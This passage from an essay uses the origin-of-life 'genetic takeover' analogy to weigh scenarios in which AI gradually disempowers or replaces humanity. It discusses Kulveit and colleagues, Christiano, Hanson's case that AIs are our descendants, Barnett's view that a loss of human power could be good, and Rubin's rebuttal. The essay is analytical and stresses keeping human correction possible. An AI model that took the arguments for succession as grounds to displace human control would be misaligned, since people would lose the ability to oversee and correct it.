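Unlike clay crystals, people have interests, can foresee a takeover and can pass laws to try to prevent it. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the inhabitants destroy most of their machines because they fear what machines might become. Christiano's proposal is milder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months. Otherwise, a rival could steal the algorithms and get ahead while the companies slowed down for safety. He admitted that few people share this view.

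In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People also act on what they expect, as when customers withdraw their money because of a rumour that their bank will fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives.

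This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends. But opposition does not always slow AI development. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may hurry to gain it first. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, including taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by getting around it.

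People can keep some functions for themselves even if machines would do them better. For example, a country could require human judges and accept slower trials. But this preserves human influence only if the judges actually decide the cases, rather than signing 200 AI-written rulings a day.

Unlike clay organisms, people can also deliberately copy information into the new replicator, by training AI systems on laws, histories and arguments about what is fair. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with faster competitors. This could help a great deal, provided people can tell whether a delegate is doing its job and replace it if it isn't.

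Competition may defeat all of this. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. The first devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, while the second spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually dispense with its own people.

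How quickly this happens depends on how much restraint slows growth. If two economies start out equal and grow by 3% and 5% a year, the faster one is about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. A country can live safely beside a neighbour that much larger, as Canada does beside the far larger United States. But if AI let the faster economy grow by 30% a year, it would be about ten times as large after ten years. Restraint that a country could safely maintain for generations at ordinary growth rates might then become dangerous within a decade.

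Selection between countries is also quite different from selection between bacteria, because there are only a few leading AI powers, they can negotiate, and they rarely eliminate one another. Davidson emphasizes this difference, and it does weaken the evolutionary argument, which works best with many competitors and many generations. But governments and companies copy successful rivals, so a practice can spread in a few years without any country disappearing. Decision-makers are also part of this process. A LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's essay argues that people who build AI out of patriotism partly deceive themselves about how much control they have. If a nation's leaders all feel that they have no choice, they are not using the foresight they still have.

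So the disanalogy is real, but its importance depends on whether people can act together. A single company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt. Refusing costs each company much less if all of them, including foreign rivals, have to follow the same rule.

### What could become of people

The model suggests three possible outcomes for humans. They could disappear, as clay did from the organisms it had started. They could keep doing work that AI cannot do without, as RNA does for cells. Or they could survive under AI control, as mitochondria do inside cells controlled by the nucleus.

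Working horses show how people could be displaced, like clay in the genetic takeover model, without anyone wishing them harm. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers who bought tractors had nothing against horses, but they needed the land that grew the horses' feed. People, unlike horses, own property and vote. If they were nevertheless being displaced, food, land and energy would become more expensive relative to human incomes, and mines and power stations would come to run without people on site.

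Scientific American offers some hope. Bacteria did not vanish when plants and animals evolved, because new ways of living left many of the old ones open. Machines don't need oxygen or food, so perhaps they could move out into the solar system and leave the Earth to us. This hope is weaker where machines need the same land and sunlight as farms.

People would resemble RNA if they kept some essential job that AI could not take over, such as repairs no robot could do. Unlike RNA, they could then bargain. If governments and companies still made concessions when people refused to work, that would suggest people held such a position.

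Humans could remain essential to AI systems and still be disempowered, just as human cells control the mitochondria they need to survive. People might maintain the power lines while AI systems decided where they lived, what they heard and whom they could talk to. They would then have no practical way to withhold their labor together. Signs of this would include people losing the ability to run anything without AI, and strikes, elections and court rulings no longer changing what happened.

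Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring disempowerment through figures such as labour's share of the economy, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would measure how much people had handed over, but would not easily distinguish the three fates. Testing what happens when one side withdraws would be more informative. A city could run its hospitals without AI for a day each year and see what failed. A parliament could reverse an important decision by an AI system and check, six months later, whether the decision had really changed.

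None of the three fates covers people whom AI systems do not need but look after anyway. The biological model offers no example of this, because kindness plays no part in what a cell keeps. It could still happen if AI systems cared about people. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much comfort to take from current systems mostly seeming nice. Kulveit and colleagues use a less cheerful comparison, North America's Indigenous peoples. In some ways their art and traditions are flourishing more than ever, but they have little influence over the states they live in.

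### Whether succession would be good

Forecasting that AI will replace humans is different from recommending it, but Moravec did both. He expected machines to displace us and was happy to call them our children. The economist Robin Hanson defends a similar view in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette. He defines "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and points out that for at least 10,000 years most of this has been culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AI systems human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship and a love of liberty, and those systems will probably pass some of them on. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them for being strange is an evolutionary mistake.

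Hanson asks the reader to imagine someone who wants to stop people from leaving the Earth because space is bigger and the people who live there might one day dominate. Most of us would find this absurd, because the space people would be our descendants. Hanson thinks of AIs as descendants too, ones that spread into new kinds of mind instead of new places. This is his best argument, because we do not usually think we are entitled to prevent future generations from becoming different from us, and our ancestors would have disliked much about how we live.

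However, Hanson wrote this in 2023, when he also thought AI was at least decades from being able to replace people in most of their tasks. If AI descendants arrived over two centuries, each generation would have time to know and influence the next. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, they would arrive before many of today's children have left school.

The decline of the aristocracy gives a different reason for optimism. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett argues that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The industrial revolution reduced the aristocrats' influence, and few people now think that was bad. Millidge had used the same history to warn owners of capital. Both lessons can be right, since a change may be bad for those who lose power but good overall. But the aristocrats lost power to other people,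 who could enjoy the benefits. If AI systems replace us and have no experiences, the result will be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a world with nobody there to enjoy it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin objects to the idea that machines would be humanity's heirs. Writers like Moravec say that "we" will become machines, but Rubin doubts that any "we" would survive the change. Moravec admits that immortals would have to discard their old memories and interests bit by bit to keep up with their competitors. Rubin considers the reply that something human would persist in the machines, as some people think an ancient reptilian brain persists in us. He answers that evolution left old parts in place because it builds haphazardly on what is already there. Machines that redesign themselves could remove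 whatever they no longer wanted, possibly including love and curiosity.

This argument is a strong reply to Hanson, who shows that AI systems would start with a human inheritance but not that they would keep it. It is less convincing as a prediction, because beings that can edit their values may also choose to protect them, just as a parent who loves their children would refuse a pill that ended that love, however much time it saved.

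Rubin also argues that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges us to step aside. Hanson is right that natural selection favours instincts that help descendants, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to obey those instincts. Natural selection also works against contraception, and few people think that makes contraception wrong. Survival under competition shows only that something was good at surviving, so the decline of the Shakers, for example, isn't evidence of how well they lived.

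Critics of succession shouldn't conclude that every transfer of control is bad. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI which shared our aims might govern better than we do. Keeping every decision in human hands could then be a serious mistake. But before handing over the tax office, the courts and the army for good, people would need to know that the AI did share those aims, because after a completed takeover they couldn't take back control to correct a mistake.
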